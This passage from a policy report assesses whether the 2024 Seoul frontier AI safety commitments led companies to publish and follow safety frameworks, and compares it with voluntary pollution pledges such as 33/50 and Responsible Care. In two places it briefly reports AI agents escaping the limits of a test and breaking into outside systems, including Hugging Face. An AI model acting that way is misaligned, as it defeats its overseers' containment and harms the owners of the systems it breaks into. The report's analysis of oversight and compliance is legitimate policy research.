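On this estimate, the pledge accounts for five to seven of the nine frameworks that were public in early 2025. It brought about three of them forward and caused another two to four that would not otherwise have existed by the end of 2026. The estimate of three is less certain than it looks, because it combines the low chance for 2025 with the low chance for 2026, and the high chance with the high. Combining a low chance for 2025 with a high one for 2026 gives 5.5 frameworks brought forward, and the opposite combination gives one.

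The result depends heavily on Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Someone who thinks the Forum mattered more might give each of them a 60% chance of publishing by February 2025 without the pledge. The high total for that date would then rise from 3.8 to 4.6, and the number brought forward would fall from 3.3 to 2.5. The number caused by the pledge would stay the same, because these companies would very probably have published under SB 53 anyway.

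For Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, "brought forward" mostly means up to about 11 months earlier (February 2025 instead of January 2026), which is a long time in this field. Amazon published its tests of Nova Premier during that period, and without a framework it would have had no thresholds to test the model against.

The frameworks that the pledge most probably caused are weaker. Cohere, G42 and Nvidia account for more than half of that group whichever set of probabilities is used, and two of those three set no capability threshold. Six late adopters committed on paper to capability testing. By the same calculation, only one or two of them would have had no framework by the end of 2026 without the pledge, and almost three adopted theirs earlier because of it.

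### Did the pledge shape the laws?

If it did, the estimate understates the pledge's effect, because it counts a framework written for SB 53 as one that would have appeared anyway.

The best evidence that the pledge influenced SB 53 is in the law's opening findings, where California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that reporting was not consistent enough. By then 12 companies had a framework. The estimate implies that without the pledge, only five to seven would have had one in early 2025, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would probably have been missing. Legislators would have had more difficulty calling this an industry practice, and companies could have argued more easily that a legal duty was premature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds an emerging consensus in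 American state bills on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

But California was already heading towards a law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. After vetoing the bill, Newsom set up an expert working group (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025), which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill based on the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the law's approach to the same report and says that SB 53 then inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. None of these steps depended on the Seoul commitments, though the working group could draw on the frameworks published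 by then.

Similar wording is weak evidence of Seoul's influence, because the texts draw on the same earlier sources. SB 53 and the Seoul commitments both refer to protecting "unreleased model weights", but companies had already promised this to the White House in 2023. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, much as the governments defined frontier AI at Seoul. But the European Parliament had approved the Act's definition two months before the summit. Neither SB 53 nor the Code's ten commitments mention Seoul.

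Some people worked on several of these efforts. Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the Seoul commitments in the governments' press release, chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the rubric for grading frameworks discussed earlier, was a vice-chair of another. They could have carried ideas about thresholds from the first company frameworks to the Code without relying on the pledge. The Code also differs from the pledge on publication, where copying would be easiest to see.

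If the pledge had a modest influence on SB 53, the estimate would change only slightly. Suppose that without the pledge, the law would have been 20% less likely to pass, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would have published after February 2025 only because of the law. About half a framework would then move from "brought forward" to "caused".

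## Who checked whether the promises were kept after Paris?

No government appears to have published an assessment of whether the signatories' frameworks meet the Seoul commitments. Non-profits did the public checking, relying mostly on what companies chose to release. The UK government says it discusses the frameworks with developers, so companies may have faced harder questions in private. More is on record for the UK than for South Korea or France because British politicians asked ministers about this directly.

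### The Paris summit

The Paris summit was the obvious place for a review, since the frameworks were due by the time it opened. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the governments also hoped, when the Seoul summit closed, to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks and discuss them before the Paris summit.

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds and doesn't identify which companies had published a framework. The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025) covers the pledge in half a sentence. The participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, then wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Noting a promise is weaker than endorsing it, and much weaker than asking who has kept it. The statement also lists coming events, including a summit in Kigali and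 a UNESCO forum on the ethics of AI, but doesn't make examining the frameworks part of any of them.

France and South Korea were among the 58 countries that signed the statement. The UK, which had launched the pledge with South Korea, did not sign, and neither did the United States, home to 11 of the pledge's 20 signatories. The British minister Twycross (2025) later told a member of the House of Lords that the UK agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "enough practical clarity" on global governance. That suggests the UK wanted a firmer statement on governance, though not necessarily one about the companies' frameworks.

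The French hosts were interested in more than severe risks, and much of the statement is about jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, complained that the summit had turned to "boosterism" and abandoned the caution of earlier meetings.

The UK government did not track on its own website whether companies kept their promises. As of June 2026, it had last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, when it added the final signatories. Readers could not tell from the page that Inflection, unlike Anthropic, had published nothing.

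### What ministers told Parliament

In July 2025, the UK technology ministry answered three written questions about compliance, including one about what it was doing to help ensure that every signatory honoured its commitments. The minister replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. She added that the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the government's testing body, was continuing to discuss with all major developers how they were implementing their frameworks.

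The other two questions concerned Google. The first, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was whether ministers would discuss compliance with the company. The second, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, was a request for the ministry's assessment of Google's compliance in the case of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ministry gave the same reply to both, five days apart. The minister welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but she offered no assessment.

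Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its promise (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Their open letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), came from PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. The lawmakers based the accusation on Commitment VIII, which asks companies to explain how outsiders help assess their models.

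Whether Google broke the pledge is less clear than the lawmakers suggested in their letter. Under Commitment VIII, companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", and neither it nor Commitment VII sets a publication deadline. Google could argue that a late report still kept the promise, and the lawmakers could reply that a report is far less useful once the public is already using the model. Amazon and xAI also published test results weeks after releasing a model, so the same question arose for at least three signatories, and a single ruling by a reviewer could have settled it for all of them.

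The government was no more forthcoming later. In January 2026, the ministry was asked whether the AI Security Institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. It replied that it "does not give a running commentary" on which models are being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There are fair reasons for this, since a developer may share an unreleased model only in confidence, and details of a weapons test could help an attacker. But neither reason prevents a government from saying whether a company has published a framework online.

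In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records that Narayan pointed first to existing rules on how people use AI, and then to new powers over illegal content from chatbots. Neither covers what a developer must test before release. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. By then OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

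South Korea has also dealt with developers individually. In June 2026 it became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Such a partnership could give officials a close view of one company, but it would give them no information about the signatories that never published.

### Later summits and newer pledges

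The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced new promises but no check on whether earlier ones had been kept. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, calls the summit the first of the series in the Global South. The hosts cared most about who benefits from AI, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from safety to adoption and development.

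In the voluntary New Delhi commitments, companies said they would publish statistics, drawn from anonymised data, on how people use their models. Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make 'New Delhi AI Impact Pledge'* gives the deadline as the next AI summit. The Seoul pledge worked the same way, with a document due at a summit hosted by another government. The new commitments did not formally replace the Seoul ones, because they cover a different subject. The Seoul text has no end date, so its promises about testing and halting still stand on paper.

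Geneva will host the next summit in 2027, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The Swiss president wants it to focus on international law and commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. That focus would suit a review of the Seoul commitments better than New Delhi's theme did, but Switzerland has not announced a review. The United Arab Emirates, home of G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, will host in 2028.

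Governments and charities have kept asking developers to sign new pledges. In September 2026 six Seoul signatories joined a White House accord on audits and internal controls. In December several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes their aim as a "human-centred approach" to AI. A company that has broken an earlier pledge loses little by signing another if there is no official record that it broke the first.

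### Outside trackers

Several groups did part of the checking. All of them appear earlier in this report as sources of evidence, and they differed in what they could find out.

| Check | Who runs it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and comparison of frameworks | METR | Who has published, and which common elements each framework contains | How strong an element is, or whether staff follow it |
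| Seoul report card | The Midas Project | Whether each of the original 16 companies publicly kept each part of the pledge | Tests and policies that companies keep private |
| Framework scores | SaferAI | How complete and firm the written promises are | What companies do in practice |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Published tests, policies and survey answers for nine leading companies | Anything about the other 13 signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft |
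| Reporting framework for the G7 code of conduct | OECD | Companies' own answers to a common set of questions | Whether those answers are accurate |

Nearly everything outsiders know about compliance comes from these groups. Even the ITU, a United Nations agency, took its figures on who had kept the pledge from the Midas Project's tracker.

Outside counts of the companies that fell short range from six to ten, because each uses its own definition of falling short. Only the governments that launched the pledge could have said with authority whether, for example, IBM's summary of its existing practices satisfied it.

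The trackers also have ties that an official reviewer might avoid. METR and SaferAI advised companies whose frameworks they later assessed, and the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute campaign for stricter conduct. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but a company with a bad grade can easily point to them in its defense.

No one has to keep these projects going, either. The assessments from METR, the Midas Project and SaferAI date from 2025, and several frameworks have changed since. The Future of Life Institute's grades are more recent but leave out most of the signatories.

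The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the one official scheme among the five. It collects and publishes companies' reports on how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Every company answers the same questions, so the answers are easier to compare than frameworks with different structures. The scheme is separate from the Seoul commitments, but a company can use it to describe the same work. Amazon, for example, cites its own safety framework in its report.

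In its report to the OECD, Amazon claimed "maximal capability assessments", which does not fit its own account of the Nova Premier tests. Anyone can compare the two documents. A reviewer would have asked Amazon to explain the difference, but the OECD does not audit the answers it publishes.

The institutions with private access therefore publish almost nothing about compliance, and most public assessments come from groups with little or no such access. For example, the AI Security Institute may well know whether Mistral has an internal framework, but the non-profits can only record that Mistral has not released one.

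### Three changes that nobody ruled on

Signatories may change their approach, but the UK government's text requires them to tell the public and give "their reasons". This promise is one of the easiest in the pledge to check, because a reviewer needs only the old and new versions and whatever the company published with the new one. Three revisions had quite different results.

xAI removed specific thresholds from its framework between the draft of February 2025 and the final version of August. It does not appear to have explained why. xAI could say that a draft is not yet an approach, so it had nothing to explain. But the draft was also what xAI had to show when the deadline arrived. If it counted as the company's framework in February, then removing its thresholds was a change in August, and the duty to give reasons applied.

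When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, in version 3.0 of its policy, it explained why in detail. It argued that pausing could hand the lead to less careful rivals, that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that no single company could easily achieve the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states. It is unclear whether any explanation is enough to revise Commitment IV. If a good reason is enough, a company could drop its promise to halt as soon as it had one.

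The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival's system would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm than before. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

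The reasoning is sound for one company and one rival. If anyone can download a model that guides a novice through making a toxin, OpenAI's refusal to give the same guidance protects fewer people. It still protects some, because not every attacker will find the other model or manage to run it. But if every developer adopts the clause, each could relax its standards to just above those of the least careful company, which would then determine the standard for the whole industry. The Seoul text doesn't clearly forbid this, since it lets companies take "other relevant risk factors" into account when they set thresholds.

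xAI apparently gave no reasons for its change, Anthropic gave long ones, and OpenAI published in advance the conditions for a future change. No official was responsible for telling xAI to explain itself or for deciding whether the other two changes were compatible with Commitment IV. A ruling on any of the three would also have guided other signatories, including Meta, which in April 2026 loosened its own promise to stop development.

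### What would a minimal review have needed?

Checking whether companies had kept their promises would have needed someone to do it, a date, a checklist and a rule that the results be published. None of these requires a new law or access to a company's models.

The AI Security Institute is the natural candidate to check the promises because it has technical staff and already discusses the frameworks with developers. But it relies on companies' goodwill to see models before release, and it could lose that access by publishing a list of failures. A separate panel would avoid this problem. Governments had already backed an independent panel to write the International AI Safety Report, and they could have asked a similar group to read the frameworks while the institute continued its private work with developers. The pledge provides for companies to share confidential details with an "appointed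 body", but the governments behind it never publicly appointed one for this purpose.

A sensible date for the first review would have been a month after the Paris summit, late enough to include Nvidia's framework. Repeating the review at each summit would have presented OpenAI's and xAI's revisions to the meeting in New Delhi.

The eight commitments already supply most of the checklist.

| No. | Question for the reviewer | Can public documents answer it? |
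|---|---|---|
| I | Did the company assess the risks of its newest frontier model before release? | Only if it published the results and dates |
| II | Does it state thresholds that someone could check, with reasons and examples? | Yes |
| III | Does it say which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights? | Yes for the plan, rarely for whether it works |
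| IV | Does it say what it will do at a threshold, and when it would stop? | Yes |
| V | Has it improved its methods since the last review? | Partly |
| VI | Has it assigned roles and enough resources? | Yes for roles, rarely for resources |
| VII | Has it reported on all this, and said where it is withholding something? | Mostly |
| VIII | Does it say which outsiders check its work, or admit that none do? | Yes |

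Reviewers should add a ninth question: what has the company changed since the last review, and did it explain why? With this question, they would have found xAI's missing thresholds using two documents on the company's own website.

For each question, the reviewer could record that a company had met the commitment, partly met it, not met it, or argued that it did not apply. The last option is useful for firms such as Inflection and 01.AI, which could reasonably say that they no longer build frontier models. They would have to say so publicly, and the reviewer could check again if they released a stronger model. Each company should also get a chance to reply before publication, because a missing document sometimes has an innocent explanation.

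The work would have been modest. Answering eight questions about each of 20 companies would have required 160 judgements, about a fifth of the 780 that SaferAI's four researchers made and explained in their study. Most of the answers for companies with no framework would have taken minutes.

Publishing the failures is the most important step and the one governments would like least. When Computer Weekly asked in May 2024 whether voluntary promises were enough, the technology ministry called the commitments a "historic first". A report showing that eight of the 20 signatories had no framework a month after the deadline would have embarrassed both the companies and the ministers who had announced the pledge.

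### Would companies have signed a pledge with a reviewer?

Some companies might have refused to sign, and a pledge with few signatories would be worth little. Meta later declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which involves reporting to regulators. Developers had also been slow to give the UK the model access they had agreed to at Bletchley. A company that had never tested a model for severe risks would have had good reason to avoid a public verdict on its first attempt.

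This objection is much stronger against inspections than against the review described here. A reviewer can read a company's website without its permission, and the Midas Project graded all 16 original signatories this way. The governments could also have appointed a reviewer after the companies had signed. A few signatories might then have withdrawn, but withdrawing to avoid a review of their safety policies would have looked worse than a mediocre grade.

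It also matters which companies would have stayed away. The pledge would have lost no frameworks if the prospect of a review had deterred only the eight signatories that never published one. Amazon and Meta, the two late adopters that went on to publish tests against their own thresholds, would have been a greater loss, but neither seems likely to have refused to sign over a review of public documents alone. Both published frameworks knowing that journalists and campaigners would read them, and Amazon later invited METR to review some of its test results.

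The White House accord of September 2026 is the best evidence that developers can accept outside checks in a voluntary agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signers as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six also signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia did so only in February 2025. Under the accord, they agreed to independent audits and to have a committee of board members review progress on their internal controls. President Trump called the deal "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it.

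At first the accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the later date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five deadlines concerns publishing their findings.

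Each company will also choose its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is fair. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the deal a positive step but agrees that it leaves important questions open.

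The companies that signed the accord might not have accepted auditors in May 2024. They signed after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, when refusing would have been much harder to defend. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, so an audit clause at Seoul might have kept some important companies from joining the pledge. A yearly public review of the frameworks would have been much less demanding for companies than an audit, and it could have begun in March 2025.

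## How often do companies keep voluntary pledges in other fields?

Companies often keep the measurable part of a voluntary pledge, but it is much less clear whether pledging leads them to do more than similar companies that made no pledge. In an American programme to cut toxic pollution, about three quarters of the companies with a checkable target met it. By comparison, just over half of the late adopters that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 published a framework. But researchers still disagree about whether the American programme reduced pollution.

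A company can keep a pledge by promising something it was going to do anyway. For example, a company that plans to close its dirtiest plant next year can safely promise to cut its emissions by 20%. Judging any pledge therefore means asking both whether companies did what they promised and whether they did more than they would have done without it.

The best evidence comes from American pollution pledges of the 1990s. They are a distant comparison, but researchers have data on pollution of a kind they lack for AI. American law has required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so researchers could measure what companies did, including companies that had not signed a pledge.

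### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began 33/50, its first voluntary programme, in 1991. It wanted to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, both compared with 1988. Companies chose their own targets, and EPA's *The 33/50 Program* mentions some that promised a cut of 100%. Companies that joined got certificates and favourable publicity. They faced no penalty for refusing to join, or for joining and then dropping out, as Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*

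According to EPA's final report on the programme (1999), 1,294 companies joined, about 13% of those eligible. EPA could compare the promise with the result for 779 of them. Of these, 593 (76%) met or beat their target and 186 missed it. The other 515 made promises that EPA could not check against the 1988 figures, such as a general commitment without a number. The share of all participants that kept their promises is therefore between 46%, if all 515 broke theirs, and 86%, if all 515 kept theirs.

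The companies that missed their targets had together promised to cut releases by 54 million pounds but cut them by only 14 million. They released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990, so they made no net cut during the programme.

Nationally, releases had halved by 1994, a year early. By 1995 participants had cut theirs by 64% since 1988, compared with 40% for companies that never joined. The programme did not necessarily cause this difference of 24 percentage points.

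#### Removing the earlier trend

That comparison starts in 1988, but EPA sent its first invitations in March 1991. The US National Academies pointed out that any cut a company made in between counted towards the target, whatever the reason for it. By 1990, the 593 successful companies had already made cuts equal to 47% of what they later promised.

If the programme made participants cut pollution faster, EPA's totals should show their lead over other companies growing after it began.

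| | Average fall per year, 1988–1990 | Average fall per year, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Companies that never joined | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| Participants' lead | 7.2 points | 6.1 points |

Participants were already cutting pollution much faster than other companies before the programme existed. Both groups sped up afterwards, and the participants' lead shrank slightly, so this comparison shows no effect from the programme. The test is crude because two years is a short time to establish a trend. Participants may also have made the easy cuts first, in which case they would have slowed down without the programme.

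Other laws also explain part of the fall. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, phased out some of the 17 chemicals, including the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, whose releases fell by 88%. EPA replied that releases of the chemicals outside the treaty also halved. But Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, a 2007 review, describes a study that left out two chemicals covered by the treaty and found that joining the programme led to higher emissions.

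More careful studies found otherwise. Vidovic and Khanna concluded in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007) that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 was an independent trend and not a result of the programme. In their 2011 study, participants cut emissions by 42% over the same years and other companies by 30%. Among companies listed on the stock market, participants cut them by 42% and the others by 44%. Much of the apparent success therefore came from comparing different kinds of company, since listed companies differ less from one another.

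They then compared 126 plants that had made their own commitments with 1,908 plants that had not, all belonging to companies in the programme. Once they allowed for each plant's earlier emissions and the regulations it faced, a commitment made no significant difference. This comparison would miss any effect the programme had on a whole company.

Bi and Madhu Khanna (2012) also looked at individual plants but reached the opposite conclusion. They found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than others, although the effect weakened in some of their tests. The programme may therefore have done some good, but probably much less than the 24-point difference suggests.

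People could make the same mistake with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the pledge, so counting it as a success for the pledge is like crediting 33/50 with cuts made in 1989, before the program began.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's pledge was much vaguer. In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

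King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain how little this required. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association, which had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox tested whether members behaved differently by following 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

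Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they improved no faster. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. One weakness of the study is that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

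The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. The improvement sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved. Comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with those that didn't would have a similar problem if the pledge had influenced non-signers, for example by making a law like SB 53 easier to pass.

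A later study with more data, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), was even less favourable. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants owned by other companies. As King and Lenox had described, this could happen if a company with a poor record joins a programme to escape public pressure, then makes less effort once the pressure has eased.

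#### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a fall of roughly 15% from the same starting point. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

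Members may have reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while ordinary emissions mostly harm its neighbours. A pledge can spread useful knowledge among companies that already want to use it. AI capability testing partly resembles both cases, because a developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would suffer badly, but almost all of the harm would fall on other people.

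#### Did outside checks help?

The association eventually added outside checks. An industry representative responded to King and Lenox's research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside body.

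Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. They compared program members with non-members before and after the change to third-party certification, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

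This result is surprising because a lack of outside checking is the most common criticism of voluntary pledges. One possible explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without checking whether they reduce pollution. Audits of safety frameworks could have the same problem. For example, Cohere could pass a strict audit of its 2025 framework without ever testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

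Outside checks seem to have worked better in the nuclear industry, where a regulator could act on them. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a company to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But Rees studied a single industry with few companies and little competition, so we can't tell how much the threat of a shutdown contributed.

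Reviews that cover other environmental pledges are also discouraging. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides combined the results of nine studies of American programmes and found that the programmes fell short of expectations. A review of several programmes in Resources found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvement. These reviews include 33/50, so they are not fully independent of the studies above.

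### The White House commitments on AI

The nearest comparison to the Seoul commitments is the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of these 16 companies also signed the Seoul commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had arranged outside red-teaming. They looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

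The average company scored 53%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies scored highest on practices that the market already rewarded. All 16 reported what their models could do, for example, but 11 scored zero on protecting their models' weights.

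The average is an imperfect measure of compliance. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which made the average too high. Companies also got no credit for work they kept private, which made it too low, even though only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

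Seven of the companies were late adopters at Seoul, so their scores can be compared with what they did next.

| Late adopter | White House score, end of 2024 | Published a framework after Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes |
| Inflection AI | 37% | No |

The five companies that published a framework had averaged 60% on the earlier pledge, and the two that did not had averaged 45%. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so a company's record on the earlier pledge was at best a weak guide to whether it would keep the next one. It was a better guide to the quality of the frameworks, since the three companies with the highest scores went on to write the fullest ones.

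One of the 30 questions Wang and colleagues asked was whether a company had red-teamed its models for every risk in the commitments, including biological, chemical and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they did. None of the seven late adopters had, more than 15 months after they signed. Some companies had tested for part of the list, as Meta had for biological and chemical attacks. Still, the result suggests that a general promise to test had not led to thorough, visible testing before the frameworks appeared.

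### What went with better follow-through?

A measurable target with a date seems to have helped companies keep their pledges. 33/50 had both, and most of its checkable targets were met even though it had no penalties. Responsible Care had neither, and the association said members could "move at the pace that's right for them". Most of the White House commitments were also vague and had no deadline.

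Those features did much less to make companies change their behaviour. The best example of companies doing so is the nuclear industry, where a regulator could punish them. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. His co-author, Michael Lenox, likewise told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

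This evidence is only suggestive, because few pledges have been studied well and they differ from one another in many ways at once. The studies of certification also show that a feature can sound important yet make no difference.

The Seoul commitments contained two quite different promises, and they score differently.

| Feature | Publishing a framework | Testing models for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
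| Measurable deliverable | Yes, a public document | No, the pledge names no test or pass mark |
| Deadline | Yes, the Paris summit | Partly, before release, but with no date for reporting results |
| Outside checking | Partly, by non-profits but not governments | Partly, but only of what companies choose to publish |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Active campaigners | Yes, several groups tracked who had published | Partly, mostly when a company released a model without a report |

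The pledge was therefore fairly well designed to get companies to publish documents, but poorly designed to get them to run tests. Based on experience in other fields, we would expect a respectable share of companies to publish, and testing to change much less.

### How does Seoul compare?

Publication is a matter of formal compliance, so the right comparison is with how often companies met the stated terms of other pledges.

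| Pledge | Rate of formal compliance |
|---|---|
| 33/50, companies with a checkable target | 76% |
| 33/50, all participants | 46–86% |
| White House commitments, average score | 53% |
| Seoul, late adopters that signed in May 2024 | 54% (7 of 13) |

Seoul's rate is close to the White House average and below the 33/50 rate for checkable targets. The White House average is the share of a pledge that companies could show they had kept, while Seoul's rate is the share of companies that delivered one document. Only three to five of the 13 kept the whole promise by the Midas Project's stricter standard.

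The comparison with 33/50 is less favorable to the Seoul commitments than it looks, because many companies had to change their factories to meet their 33/50 targets, while a Seoul signatory only had to write a policy. However, the 33/50 companies set their own targets, often after doing part of the work.

Seoul's record on testing, which requires companies to change their behaviour, looks much more like the records of the other pledges. Of the 13 late adopters that signed in May 2024, only Amazon and Meta (15%) have published tests against their own thresholds. Including xAI's test results raises the rate to 23%.

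33/50 shows why estimates of a pledge's effect should exclude what companies were already doing. Meta was testing before it had a framework, so much of its testing continued an earlier trend. Amazon is then the clearest case of change, though some of its work also came before its framework. One clear case among 13 companies is a small effect, but the better studies of pollution pledges often found none.

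These figures are not strictly comparable. The pollution studies estimate an average change in emissions relative to similar companies, while the Seoul figure counts companies that reported something. Factories could not legally keep their emissions private, but an AI company could test its models in private and be counted as a failure, so the Seoul figure is a minimum for how many companies ran tests.

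### Why the comparison may mislead

Seoul's rate is very uncertain because there were few signatories. If we treat the 13 companies as a sample from a larger group of possible signatories, seven successes are compatible with an underlying rate from about 25% to 81%. The 33/50 program's rate of 76% is within that range, so we can't say with confidence that AI companies are worse at keeping promises than chemical companies were.

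Companies can also behave differently when there are few of them. A firm in an industry of thousands can hope that nobody will notice if it does nothing, but twenty AI developers can easily monitor one another, and journalists can quickly check them all. King and Lenox also cite the theory that small groups need fewer penalties, because one or two members may care enough about the shared reputation to take on most of the burden of protecting it. For both reasons, we would expect better results from Seoul than from Responsible Care.

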